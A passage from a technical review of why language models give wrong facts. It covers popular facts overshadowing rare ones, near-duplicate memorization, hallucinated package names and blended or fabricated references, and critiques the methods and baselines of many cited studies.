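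In the task about places, the competing facts share little except the question, "Where was this event location?" In one published group, the answer is "Dubai" for five events, including a composer's move to Paris and a survey of an island, and "Istanbul" for a sixth, a company moving its headquarters. Answering "Dubai" for the company could just reflect a preference for the most common answer to that question, as the popularity account predicts.

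Experiments with random tokens separate the two explanations better. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models on many groups of statements. Each statement had four shared tokens, one distinguishing token and a one-token answer. At a popularity ratio of 5:1, a training set of 2.6 million tokens would contain about 72,000 groups, each with its own popular answer. If popularity alone determined the errors, a popular answer from another group would be just as likely as the one from the same group.

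The models went through a stage in which they gave a group's popular answer to its rare prompt almost as often as to its popular prompts. They therefore gave the rare prompt that answer more often than equally common answers from other groups, which is the most important prediction of the gist hypothesis. But the tokens were random, so the prompts in a group shared wording but not meaning, and the errors did not require gist memory.

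### Do larger models overshadow more?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that overshadowing increases with model size because larger models compress information more efficiently, which can merge a rare fact into a common pattern. This seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models produce more accurate references.

The formula makes the evidence for an effect of size look stronger than it is. The earlier paper reports R on random tokens for five Pythia models, which have similar designs.

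| Pythia model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

Making the model about 18 times larger raised the average by less than five points, and at 100:1 the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest. Making the popular set ten times more common had a much bigger effect. Llama-2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, averaged around 90%, but they come from other developers.

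Huang and colleagues found that the effect of model size depends on when training stops. They tested four Pythia models after every pass through the training text, using 500 popular and 500 rare prompts. In many settings, R rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models began overshadowing sooner but also recovered faster, so size could appear to worsen the problem if training stopped early and to reduce it if training stopped later.

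They explain this by how much each kind of statement contributes to the training error. At first, popular statements account for most of the error, so training concentrates on them and the model applies their answers too widely. Once the model has learned them, rare statements account for more of the remaining error, and training begins to correct the model's errors on those. The simple error-correcting network described earlier behaves similarly.

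Recovery was also faster at higher popularity ratios, which seems to contradict the formula for P. But Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, so a higher ratio left fewer rare facts to learn. With 2.6 million tokens, there would be about 72,000 rare facts at 5:1 but only about 4,300 at 100:1. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of having fewer rare facts.

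The researchers also found that as overshadowing declined, some attention heads began to focus strongly on the distinguishing token. For some prompts that a 410-million-parameter model still got wrong, removing many of its internal connections made it give the right answer. This suggests that the rare fact was already in the weights when the model was still answering with the popular one. But the researchers chose how many connections to keep by checking which number most favored the right answer, so the method may have made the fact look more accessible than it was.

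Larger models could produce better references and still overshadow more, because R is not the total error rate. Suppose a small model gets 80% of rare facts wrong, and a quarter of those errors are the popular neighbor's value. A larger model gets only 35% wrong, but two-thirds of those errors are the neighbor's value. In this invented example, overshadowing accounts for 20% of the small model's answers and about 23% of the larger model's. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to report accuracy on rare facts alongside R and classify the remaining errors.

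The amount of training probably matters too. A 7-billion-parameter model has more than 350 parameters for every token in a 19.6-million-token training set, and the models in these experiments are trained on the same text many times. Commercial models train on far more tokens than they have parameters. Huang and colleagues suggest that many rare facts never get enough training to recover when there is so much varied text.

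### Learning the pattern before the details

Artificial biographies are closer to ordinary facts than random tokens are. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used set describing 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, each covering a different aspect of the person's life and using one of about 50 templates. The details are drawn at random, so a model cannot infer someone's birthplace from where they studied.

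Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted these biographies and trained a small model with 44 million parameters. To check that it had learned the facts and not just the sentences, they tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person. It learned in three stages:

1. It quickly learned how common each value was overall, such as which cities often appeared as birthplaces.
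2. Its performance then stopped improving for a while, at the level of a model that knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. It gradually learned which details belonged to which person.

The model thus learned the general pattern well before the exact details. The gist hypothesis similarly combines a strong pattern with a weak detail, but the wrong answers during the plateau would be guesses of the right type. The model would name a city when asked for a birthplace, and would choose common cities more often, but it would not favor the birthplaces of similar people.

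This changed once the model began to learn individual facts. It then gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training text, though it was less confident than about people it had learned. Its confidence does not show whose details it gave. Researchers know every name and value in such a dataset, so they could test directly for substitution by counting how often the wrong birthplace belonged to someone with a similar name, and comparing that with how often the model gave other, equally common birthplaces.

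The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, apparently because the model learned from the popular people a general way to retrieve facts, which it could then use for everyone. Too much imbalance, however, slowed the learning of rare people and led to overfitting. The popular and rare people in this experiment shared mainly the format of their biographies, and most of the wording that identified them differed. Popular examples may therefore help a model learn rare facts when the two share only a format, but hinder it when the identifying words also overlap.

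New facts, however, damaged old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the original biographies into the new text reduced the lasting damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The model's attention patterns barely changed, and a much simpler network with no attention showed the same behavior. Both results suggest that fine-tuning damaged the stored associations, as interference in shared weights would.

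### Exact copies and near-copies

The biographies repeat the same fact in different words. Natural text also contains passages that use nearly the same words but state different facts. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much such near-copies strengthen a model's memory.

They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and added them, along with altered copies, to the training text of four models, the largest with under 3 billion parameters. They then tested how well the models' word probabilities revealed which passages had been in the training text. They calculated ρ by comparing this result with the effect of adding exact copies. An altered copy with ρ = 0.5 strengthens memory of the original passage half as much as an exact copy does.

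| Change to each copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.70 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by another model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The first two rows cover all four models, and the others cover only GPT-Neo 1.3B. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced had more effect than one exact copy. The researchers call this mosaic memory, because the model assembles its memory of a passage from several similar ones.

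Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing 10 tokens gave a ρ of 0.65 when the new tokens suited the context and 0.54 when they were random. Copies with 15 random replacements still had a ρ of 0.43, higher than for any paraphrase, and the paraphrases with the most effect kept the most original wording.

Near-copies are common even in cleaned training text. Shilov and colleagues selected passages with about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a large public dataset from which its developers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies that differed by 14 edits or fewer. Some near-copies come from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which use almost the same template and differ only in the name and a few details.

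Those articles all reinforce the same template, but each gives a different name and different details. A model could therefore learn the template well but each commune's details poorly, and might then confuse details from different communes. This is an extrapolation, because ρ measures memory for a whole passage, not for the words that differ between articles. Researchers could test it by asking a model for one commune's details and checking whether the wrong answers belong to communes with similar articles.

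If near-copies work mainly through shared words, "gist" may be a misleading name for what the model retains, but this may depend on the model's size. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated how 1,000 documents and altered versions of them, including Chinese, French and German translations, would each change a model's weights during training. In small models, the changes mostly reflected surface features such as the language. As models became more capable, a document and its translation changed the weights in increasingly similar directions.

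They also compared about 190 million documents from a web dataset. As the collection grew, each document's closest neighbor became more similar in meaning, and beyond roughly 10 million documents this happened faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. Large models therefore both respond more to shared meaning and train on documents whose closest neighbors are more similar.

Kazdan and colleagues studied documents with the same meaning, whereas two papers on scaling laws have related meanings and different authors. Their study also measured changes to the weights, not wrong answers. Still, a list of competitors based only on shared words may work for a small model but miss some of the facts that a larger one confuses.

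## Matching wrong answers to the training data

Researchers who study already trained models cannot control how often a fact appears in the training text. Instead, they count how often it appears there, or in a substitute such as Wikipedia, and compare the counts with the model's mistakes. Most of this work concerns the risk of error, the lowest of the three levels of forecast. A few studies examine which wrong value the model gives. None predicts which field will be wrong, because each question asks for only one field.

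### Rare facts and the risk of error

Two 2023 studies, one led by Nikhil Kandpal and the other by Alex Mallen, found that models answer more accurately when the facts they need are common in text. Ni and colleagues used three separate counts to measure how common a fact is: the popularity of the question's subject, the popularity of the true answer, and the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. They correlated each count with accuracy while holding the other two constant.

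For films, right answers had a correlation of 0.08 to 0.35 with co-occurrence across six models, and practically none with the director's popularity. Among films that are equally well known and appear equally often with their directors, a famous director is no easier to name than an obscure one. For birthplaces, by contrast, the fame of the true city was the best predictor of a right answer in two of the three models (0.26 and 0.32). This is what one would expect if the models were guessing famous cities, since they would be right whenever a player came from one.

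Ni and colleagues also report that, among facts with similar co-occurrence, models did better when the true answer accounted for more of what people write about the subject. This would fit the gist hypothesis, because a subject with fewer competing associations should cause fewer mix-ups, but it is hard to reconcile with their correlations. They calculate this "specificity" by dividing co-occurrence by the subject's popularity, so if co-occurrence is constant, a more specific fact must have a less popular subject. Yet in their correlations, models did better, if anything, on more popular subjects. If each group covered a wide range of co-occurrence counts, the more specific half may have contained the facts with higher counts.

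### The same fact in two directions

A model's answer may depend on which of two names comes first, even though their co-occurrence count is the same in either order. He, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, using relations that hold both ways, such as marriage. They used the open model OLMo2-32B and counted names in Dolma, the 11-terabyte text collection that accompanies the OLMo models. They asked the model yes-or-no questions such as "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?", then swapped the names and asked again. They tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names and counted the fact as recognized if the model said yes to any of them.

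The table shows results for pairs in which one name appears at least 100,000 times.

| Appearances of the other name | Spouses, common name first | Spouses, rarer name first | Siblings, common name first | Siblings, rarer name first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% | 84.3% | 83.6% |

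When both names appeared more than 100,000 times, their order made no significant difference. Order also made little difference for neighboring places, even when one of them was rare, although the model recognized only about 14% of those pairs in either order. Llama and Qwen models behaved much like OLMo on spouses and siblings.

He and colleagues suggest that well-known people are more often the subject of a sentence, so the training text mostly puts the famous name before the obscure one. A simpler possibility is that the model tends to answer yes when a question opens with a famous name. Every statement in the test was true, so this bias would produce the same gap even if the model had learned no more in that direction. Psychologists handle this problem by including false items and estimating a guessing rate, and a few hundred false statements about marriages would settle the question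 here. The bias matters for blends because it would also make the model accept more false statements that begin with a famous name.

In either case, the result indicates which way of asking about a fact is more likely to produce an error, which raw co-occurrence could not predict. But the test used only yes-or-no questions, so there was no wrong name to predict.

### Counting exact word sequences

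If rare facts cause errors, a simple count of how often a question's words appear in the training data might help predict those errors. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama, a family of models whose training text is public. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of that text and counted how often it contained each sequence of one to five tokens from the questions, and shorter sequences from the models' answers.

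The counts were weak predictors of whether an answer was right. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, when one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the question behind the right answer had the higher count about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a third set, where the model could find the answer in a supplied passage, the question counts predicted nothing. The counts for the answers had no simple relationship to accuracy. Very common answers were often wrong, apparently because they were stock phrases, but below a certain frequency, more common answers were more often right.

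The probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted whether that answer was right better than any count did. On one set of general-knowledge questions, a simple decision tree using only that probability classified 77.3% of answers correctly as right or wrong, and adding the counts raised this to 78.1%. On the other set, adding the counts raised accuracy from 58.8% to 72.7%, but accuracy there varied a lot from run to run, and a single cut-off on the model's probability already reached 64.2%. The counts also helped to catch a formatting fault. One branch of a tree isolated 57 wrong outputs, and in every published example from that branch, the model wrote "Q:" instead of an answer.

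Part of the trouble is that 44% of the five-token sequences in the harder set's questions appear nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens. Even parts of an ordinary phrase like "Asked king to send him" are missing. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has seen the fact in other words. The counts also ignore competitors, which should matter as much as the fact itself under the gist hypothesis.

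### Which director, singer or city

Ni and colleagues come closer to predicting which wrong answer a model will give, because they compared each wrong answer with the true one. The table lists ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model) separately from five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Popularity is the number of languages in which Wikipedia has a page on the person or place.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Birthplaces |
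|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: correct answers | 94.2% | 71.9% | 35.0% |
| ChatGPT: median popularity of wrong answers | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| ChatGPT: median popularity of the true answers it missed | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| ChatGPT: wrong answers that were distinct | 79% | 82% | 13% |
| Open models: wrong answer more popular than the true one | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Open models: wrong answer co-occurs more with the subject | 4.5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

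The earlier figure of 20% to 40% for wrong answers that co-occurred more with the subject applies only to ChatGPT. The open models' figures for films and songs are far lower.

Ni and colleagues do not report a chance baseline. For popularity it is about half, so the open models' figures for films and songs are about what random names would produce. The figures for birthplaces are clearly higher, but partly because of which questions the models missed. The players ChatGPT got wrong came from less famous cities than the players it got right (a median of 75 languages against 132), and a random city is more famous than an obscure one more than half the time.

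Chance is much lower for co-occurrence, because a random director will almost never share more documents with a film than its real director does. An open model's 5% or 10% could therefore be well above chance, even though it is much smaller than the 55% share of more popular names. Birthplaces are again the exception, because players and their home towns share a median of only one document, and a large city can easily match that by accident. To measure chance, one could pair each wrong answer with the subject of another question and count how often it still shares more documents with that subject than the correct answer does.

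ChatGPT's wrong directors appeared with the film in a median of two Wikipedia documents, and its wrong performers appeared with the song in a median of between four and five. Wikipedia therefore mentions at least half of the wrong directors alongside the film, which random guessing would not produce. For the open models' wrong directors and performers, the median was zero or one. By this measure, ChatGPT mostly confused the right person with someone associated with the same work, while the open models mostly guessed. This is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' finding that few of Llama-3-8B's errors depended heavily on the subject.

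ChatGPT's confidence followed the same pattern, in that it assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers that co-occurred more often with the subject. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for birthplaces. The open models had weaker correlations for films and songs, between 0.14 and 0.46. If wrong answers were all guesses, there would be little reason for a model to be more confident in those that appear more often with the subject.

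The film results call for caution for two reasons. ChatGPT gave only 828 wrong answers, so a few dozen scoring mistakes would make a difference. For example, a co-director might be marked wrong, and a co-director would naturally share documents with the film. The low median popularity of the wrong directors is also hard to interpret. In their work on correcting confidence, Ni and colleagues gave a popularity of zero to names they could not find in Wikidata, the database behind their counts. If they did the same here, the median of 5 would combine obscure real directors with people who do not exist.

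Wrong birthplaces and wrong directors would have to be predicted differently. ChatGPT gave 8,667 wrong birthplaces but only about 1,150 different cities, so it used each one seven or eight times on average. A short list of the most common cities could predict these errors fairly well without any information about the player. The 828 wrong directors included about 650 different names, too many for a short list to work, so any successful prediction would have to depend on the film.

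### Tracing false statements to their source

A more direct approach is to search the training text for the wrong answer itself. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts false statements into three types by what the training text contains. In Type A, the text contains the correct fact. In Type B, it contains the false statement, or a true one that becomes false out of context. In Type C, it contains neither.

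One of their tests used software packages, which are bundles of code that programmers install by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A registry lists every real package, so anyone can check whether a name exists. Of the 29 names that Llama-3-70B had apparently made up, 21 (72%) appeared in C4, a large public collection of web text. C4 is only a stand-in for Llama 3's training text, which Meta has not published. OLMo's real training text is available, and 28 of 73 such names (38%) appeared in it.

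Even 38% is hard to interpret. One of the unreal names was "container", an ordinary word found in any large body of text, and others were placeholders such as "my_class". Ravichander and colleagues read matching documents for five names per model and found that some names belonged to a programmer's own files or to a function inside another package, while some came from other programming languages. Others were not really errors. Python code uses "rest_framework" to refer to a real package that PyPI lists as "djangorestframework", so a model that writes the first name may be writing correct code.

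The researchers also asked models about famous meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two people rarely shared a document, which rules out copying in most cases. This does not count against the gist hypothesis, because the question supplied both names and the model only had to accept a false premise, not find a neighbor.

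In a third test, models wrongly claimed that a US senator had attended a particular college. The question again supplied the wrong college. The training text commonly contained the senator's real college, so the models had probably been trained on the right fact but failed to use it. These tests show that a model can state a false combination that no document supports, but they don't show where a wrong value comes from when the question doesn't supply one.

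Tracing a wrong answer back to the training data is much easier than predicting it. Web text contains a vast number of strings that look like package names but are not in any registry. Finding the one a model produced does not mean that anyone could have predicted it.

### Conflated and invented package names

In a much larger study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. The models recommended packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the recommendations were for packages that do not exist. The researchers were concerned about security, because an attacker can register a package under one of these names and wait for someone to install it.

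They measured how far each unreal Python name was from the nearest real one by counting the letters one would have to insert, delete or change. Of 76,489 names, 13.4% were one or two edits away, 37.9% were three to five away, and 48.6% were six or more away. The researchers suggest that a distance of three to five may indicate a shared root word, but these percentages don't show how many names were typing errors, conflations or pure inventions, because edit distance cannot identify a conflation. "Rosecrest", the false name from the memory experiments, is four edits from Gillcrest and five from Rosemond. A similar blend of longer names would be further from both and could fall into the group six or more edits away, along with pure inventions. Short names can be close even when they are unrelated, since any three-letter name is within three edits of any other.

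Counting conflations would require splitting each nonexistent package name into parts and checking whether the parts come from different real packages, preferably ones that do similar jobs. The same check on names made up for comparison would show how many matches occur by chance, since most package names use a small stock of words such as "data" and "client". Spracklen and colleagues did not do this, so their study does not give the share of conflated names.

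The study does measure one kind of substitution. The researchers compared the nonexistent Python package names with the registries of nine other languages and platforms, and 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. The other eight registries together accounted for less than 1%. So models asked for a Python package sometimes gave the name of a JavaScript one, a real value from a neighboring set. However, the npm registry held 5.1 million names, almost nine times as many as PyPI, so some of the matches must be accidental.

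Outdated facts explain almost none of the models' unreal package names. The researchers found 12,871 packages that PyPI had removed, and only 133 of them were among those names.

### Errors that come back

Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had led to a made-up name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%, with few in between.

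This split separates two kinds of error that an overall rate would combine. The names that never return look like guesses, similar to the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. The names that always return must be among the model's most likely answers to that prompt. Restricting the models to likelier words slightly raised the rate of unreal names. A search for neighbors should begin with the stable errors, although stability does not prove that a name came from a similar package. A model can also consistently give a name it has assembled from the words of the prompt.

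Corpus studies have yet to predict wrong answers as well as recurrence does. Once a model has given a made-up name, the prediction that it will give the same name next time is right at least 43% of the time. This predicts the specific wrong answer, but it relies on the model's own output rather than the training text.

Predicting a model's errors from another model's output works less well. Of the distinct made-up names, 81% each came from only one of the 16 models, even though several were versions of the same model.

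Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of nonexistent packages both named by the number either named, and the average was 0.22. The highest figure was 0.34, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The two Claude models had one of the lowest figures, 0.18, although they come from the same company.

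All five models produced the same 104 nonexistent package names, and 54 of these were one edit away from a real package's name. Churilov proposes two explanations. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name that models from several developers then learn, which would be a copied error. Or models may extend a naming convention to a case where it doesn't apply, which resembles overshadowing. For example, names that begin "@ember/" refer to parts of one larger package.

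An earlier version of Churilov's study put the shared set at 127 names. When he checked again, he found that 26 of them came only from correct code that imports a package under a different name from the one in the registry. The corrections together lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth. Ravichander and colleagues' small samples probably contain the same kind of false alarm, which will naturally turn up in the training text.

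### When different models give the same wrong answer

If wrong answers come from the training data, models that learned from similar text should make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

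In one collection, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

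Random choice is a weak baseline because the wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Suppose every model that misses a question picks the most plausible wrong option 75% of the time and the other two 15% and 10% of the time. Two models would then agree on 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%, of the questions they both miss, even if they had nothing in common beyond favoring the same option. A stricter baseline would use the wrong options that people choose, or the most famous option, as in the experiments of Abdallah and colleagues.

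Some of the agreement may come from near-duplicate models, and some comes from faulty answer keys. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. No public information links the two, but a figure that high suggests they may be nearly the same model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in a widely used test. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and in six of those cases the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

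Agreement on package names is stronger evidence, because the models have no list to choose from. Five models making up names at random would almost never all produce the same name, let alone 104 of them. But the models all answered the same 40,000 prompts, and a prompt about converting a certain file format suggests similar names to everyone. A fair baseline would be the names that people could make up from the prompt alone.

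The kind of name also affects how often different models invent the same one. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of packages for the programming language Rust, reports that 55% of the nonexistent names for modules (units of code inside a package) came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other nonexistent names. It suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to confuse modules in similar ways, while the other errors depend more on the context and the model.

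*HalluScore* (2026) reports that two Qwen models had a 69.8% overlap in the questions they got wrong, while GPT-5's overlap with other models was usually below 35%. This is useful for forecasting errors, since related models are likely to get the same questions wrong. But the overlap doesn't show whether they gave the same wrong answer, because models can fail on the same question with different answers.

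### A list written beforehand

Testing the gist hypothesis requires a different kind of study, in which researchers list a fact's close neighbors before seeing any answers, then count how many of the wrong answers are on the list. We know of no such study of an off-the-shelf model answering without multiple-choice options, though one may exist.

Several studies come close to testing whether a model's wrong answers can be predicted from its training data. Hu and colleagues chose a competing scientist in advance for each question, but they showed the model both names. Zhang and colleagues fixed the competing answer in their experiments on overshadowing, but they also wrote the training text. Ni and colleagues compared each wrong answer only with the true one, and knowing that a wrong director is more popular than the right one still leaves thousands of candidates.

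The registries that Spracklen and colleagues used had the advantage of being complete and independent of the models' answers, but they list every package, not just the neighbors of a particular one. Churilov's one-edit rule is stricter but still allows many candidates. PyPI names can use letters, digits and hyphens, so a ten-letter name has more than 700 strings one edit away. Even if a rule correctly predicted which real package name a model would get wrong, and that it would be wrong by one edit, a random pick from those strings would have less than a 1 in 700 chance of matching the error.

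Films would be an easier place to start. For each film, researchers can use Wikipedia co-occurrence counts to list the five people, other than the director, who share the most documents with it. The wrong directors ChatGPT named shared a median of two documents with the film, so this list might include a fair number of them. If it included no more of them than a list for another film with equally famous people, the second prediction of the gist hypothesis would have failed for films.

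## Wrong authors, years and venues in generated references

A reference has more fields to get wrong than a question about a film's director, which has only one answer. It lists authors, a title, a year and a venue (the journal or conference that published the work). Anyone can check each field against public records to see which ones a model gets wrong and sometimes where the wrong information came from.

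### References written from memory

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models, which had no access to search, for references on 50 computer science topics. They requested 5, 10 or 15 references at a time in eight citation styles and collected about 108,000. A program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, and a model with web search rechecked those that did not fully match. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

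The table shows how often four of the models got each field right when they wrote 15 references at a time. A DOI is a permanent code that identifies a publication.

| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.1% | 38.6% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 53.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 9.1% | 25.9% | 34.4% | 33.8% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
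| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 8.2% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4% | 12.5% | 10.9% | 21.5% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

Every model got authors right least often, at every list length. Leaving DOIs aside, venues were usually next, and titles and years were right about equally often. Chen and colleagues write that this order holds for every model, but in the last row venues were right slightly more often than titles.

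Citation style made almost no difference to accuracy, but the first two references in a list were clearly more accurate than the later ones. The models apparently start with the papers they have memorized best.

### Why author lists score so low

These results support a crude prediction of which field will be wrong, namely the author list. But they don't show that names are especially hard for models to recall. An author list contains several names, while a year is a single value, and Chen and colleagues gave each list one right-or-wrong label. If a single wrong name makes the list wrong, a model that gets each of five names right 80% of the time, independently, gets the whole list right only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time.

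By the same calculation, if the names are independent, Qwen2.5-32B would need to get each name right 67% of the time to get 13.1% of five-name lists right. That is far better than it did on titles or years. But a model that knows a paper well will get most of its authors, and a model that has never seen it will get almost none, so the true figure per name is probably lower. The length of the list could still explain much of the gap.

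The lookup may also have favored some fields. When a reference had no DOI, the program chose an OpenAlex record partly by how close its year was to the reference's. A reference with an invented title could therefore have its year marked correct, which may be why the DeepSeek model got twice as many years right as titles.

When a reference had a DOI, the program used it to look up the paper. If the model had supplied another paper's DOI, the program would have found that paper, counted the DOI as right and marked everything else wrong. That could be why Qwen2.5-32B scored higher on DOIs than on titles, unless the later web check caught most of these cases.

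### Probes for errors in each field

Besides testing whether suppressing certain neurons reduces errors, Chen and colleagues looked for signs of error inside Qwen2.5-32B using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained one probe for each field to separate wrong values from right ones, then tested it on the other fields. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random wrong value above a random right one, so chance is 0.5.

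The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own fields and between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in different fields differently. If so, that would count somewhat against whole-record substitution, in which one mistake should affect every field.

However, the probes may have learned which values are usually wrong rather than how the model represents a mistake. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. A probe could do well there by learning that certain years are wrong more often than others, which wouldn't help with venues. Probes also transferred noticeably better between fields in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B.

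### How much of a record a model remembers

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. For the real papers, the similarity between the generated and true records had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. The model reproduced records almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,000 citations.

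Niimi uses citation counts as a proxy for how often a record appears in the training text, so the result fits both the gist hypothesis and the competing hypotheses.

In an extended version of the study, Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), the model recalled titles and first authors at the lowest citation counts, but venues and numerical details only at much higher counts. The early recall of first authors is unsurprising, since many texts cite a paper only in the form "Tay et al."

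In one generated reference, for example, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title, year and first author for "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", but made up four co-authors and got the venue, volume and page range wrong. The real paper has eight authors. One of the made-up co-authors, "He, Y.", shares a surname with a real one, Junxian He, but the name is common, so this could be a coincidence.

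The two versions of the study conflict on how accurate the years are. The first reports that partly wrong records tend to have the right first author, title and year. The second calls years "essentially unlearned", although both use the same 100 records. The prompt may have affected the years, because it asked for recent papers and its template contained the year 2023.

Niimi also reports that GPT-4.1 could conflate even highly cited papers when their titles and authors overlapped. The gist hypothesis predicts this, but a simple effect of repetition does not, because repetition should make errors about highly cited papers less likely. However, the study used only 100 references, too few to show how common such mix-ups are.

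Niimi's clearest example of a blended reference comes from marketing. When asked about RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by their past purchases, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 paper by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", and placed it in a real journal. Niimi traces the first two authors to a 2007 paper on product preferences, and the start of the title to a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee.

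The 2005 paper is closely related to the request, since it is about RFM analysis and its title also begins "RFM and CLV". The 2007 paper shares little with the request except the field of marketing. Someone who listed the likely sources beforehand would probably have included Fader and left out Chitturi.

### Near misses and how to score them

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references in four academic fields from ten commercial models. A program compared each reference with three databases and scored it out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. References that scored 80 or more counted as real. By this measure, the share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

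Naser then sorted the hallucinated references by score.

| Best score | Naser's label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 65 to 79 | Probably real | 58.3% |
| 50 to 64 | Near miss | 31% |
| 30 to 49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Outright fabrication | 6.0% |

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them. But most references in the largest group are not distorted. A model with web search checked 75 of them and confirmed 71 as genuine. Counting the whole group as real lowers the hallucination rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

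The scoring also misses the kind of blend that matters most here, because a reference with a real title and the right year scores 80 and counts as real even if every author is wrong. DeepSeek-V3's claim that Kaplan wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* would count as real if it came with the right year. Naser's rates therefore include many fine references and leave out some clear substitutions.

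### Asking for a particular paper

When a model selects which papers to cite, it can stick to ones it has memorized. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, prevented this by selecting the papers themselves, 931 in total, from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each paper and asked for a complete record in BibTeX, a common file format for references. All three models could search the web.

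About 83.6% of the fields were correct, but only 50.9% of the records had no errors. The "popular" papers were the most cited from 2010 to 2022, and the "recent" ones came out in 2025 and 2026.

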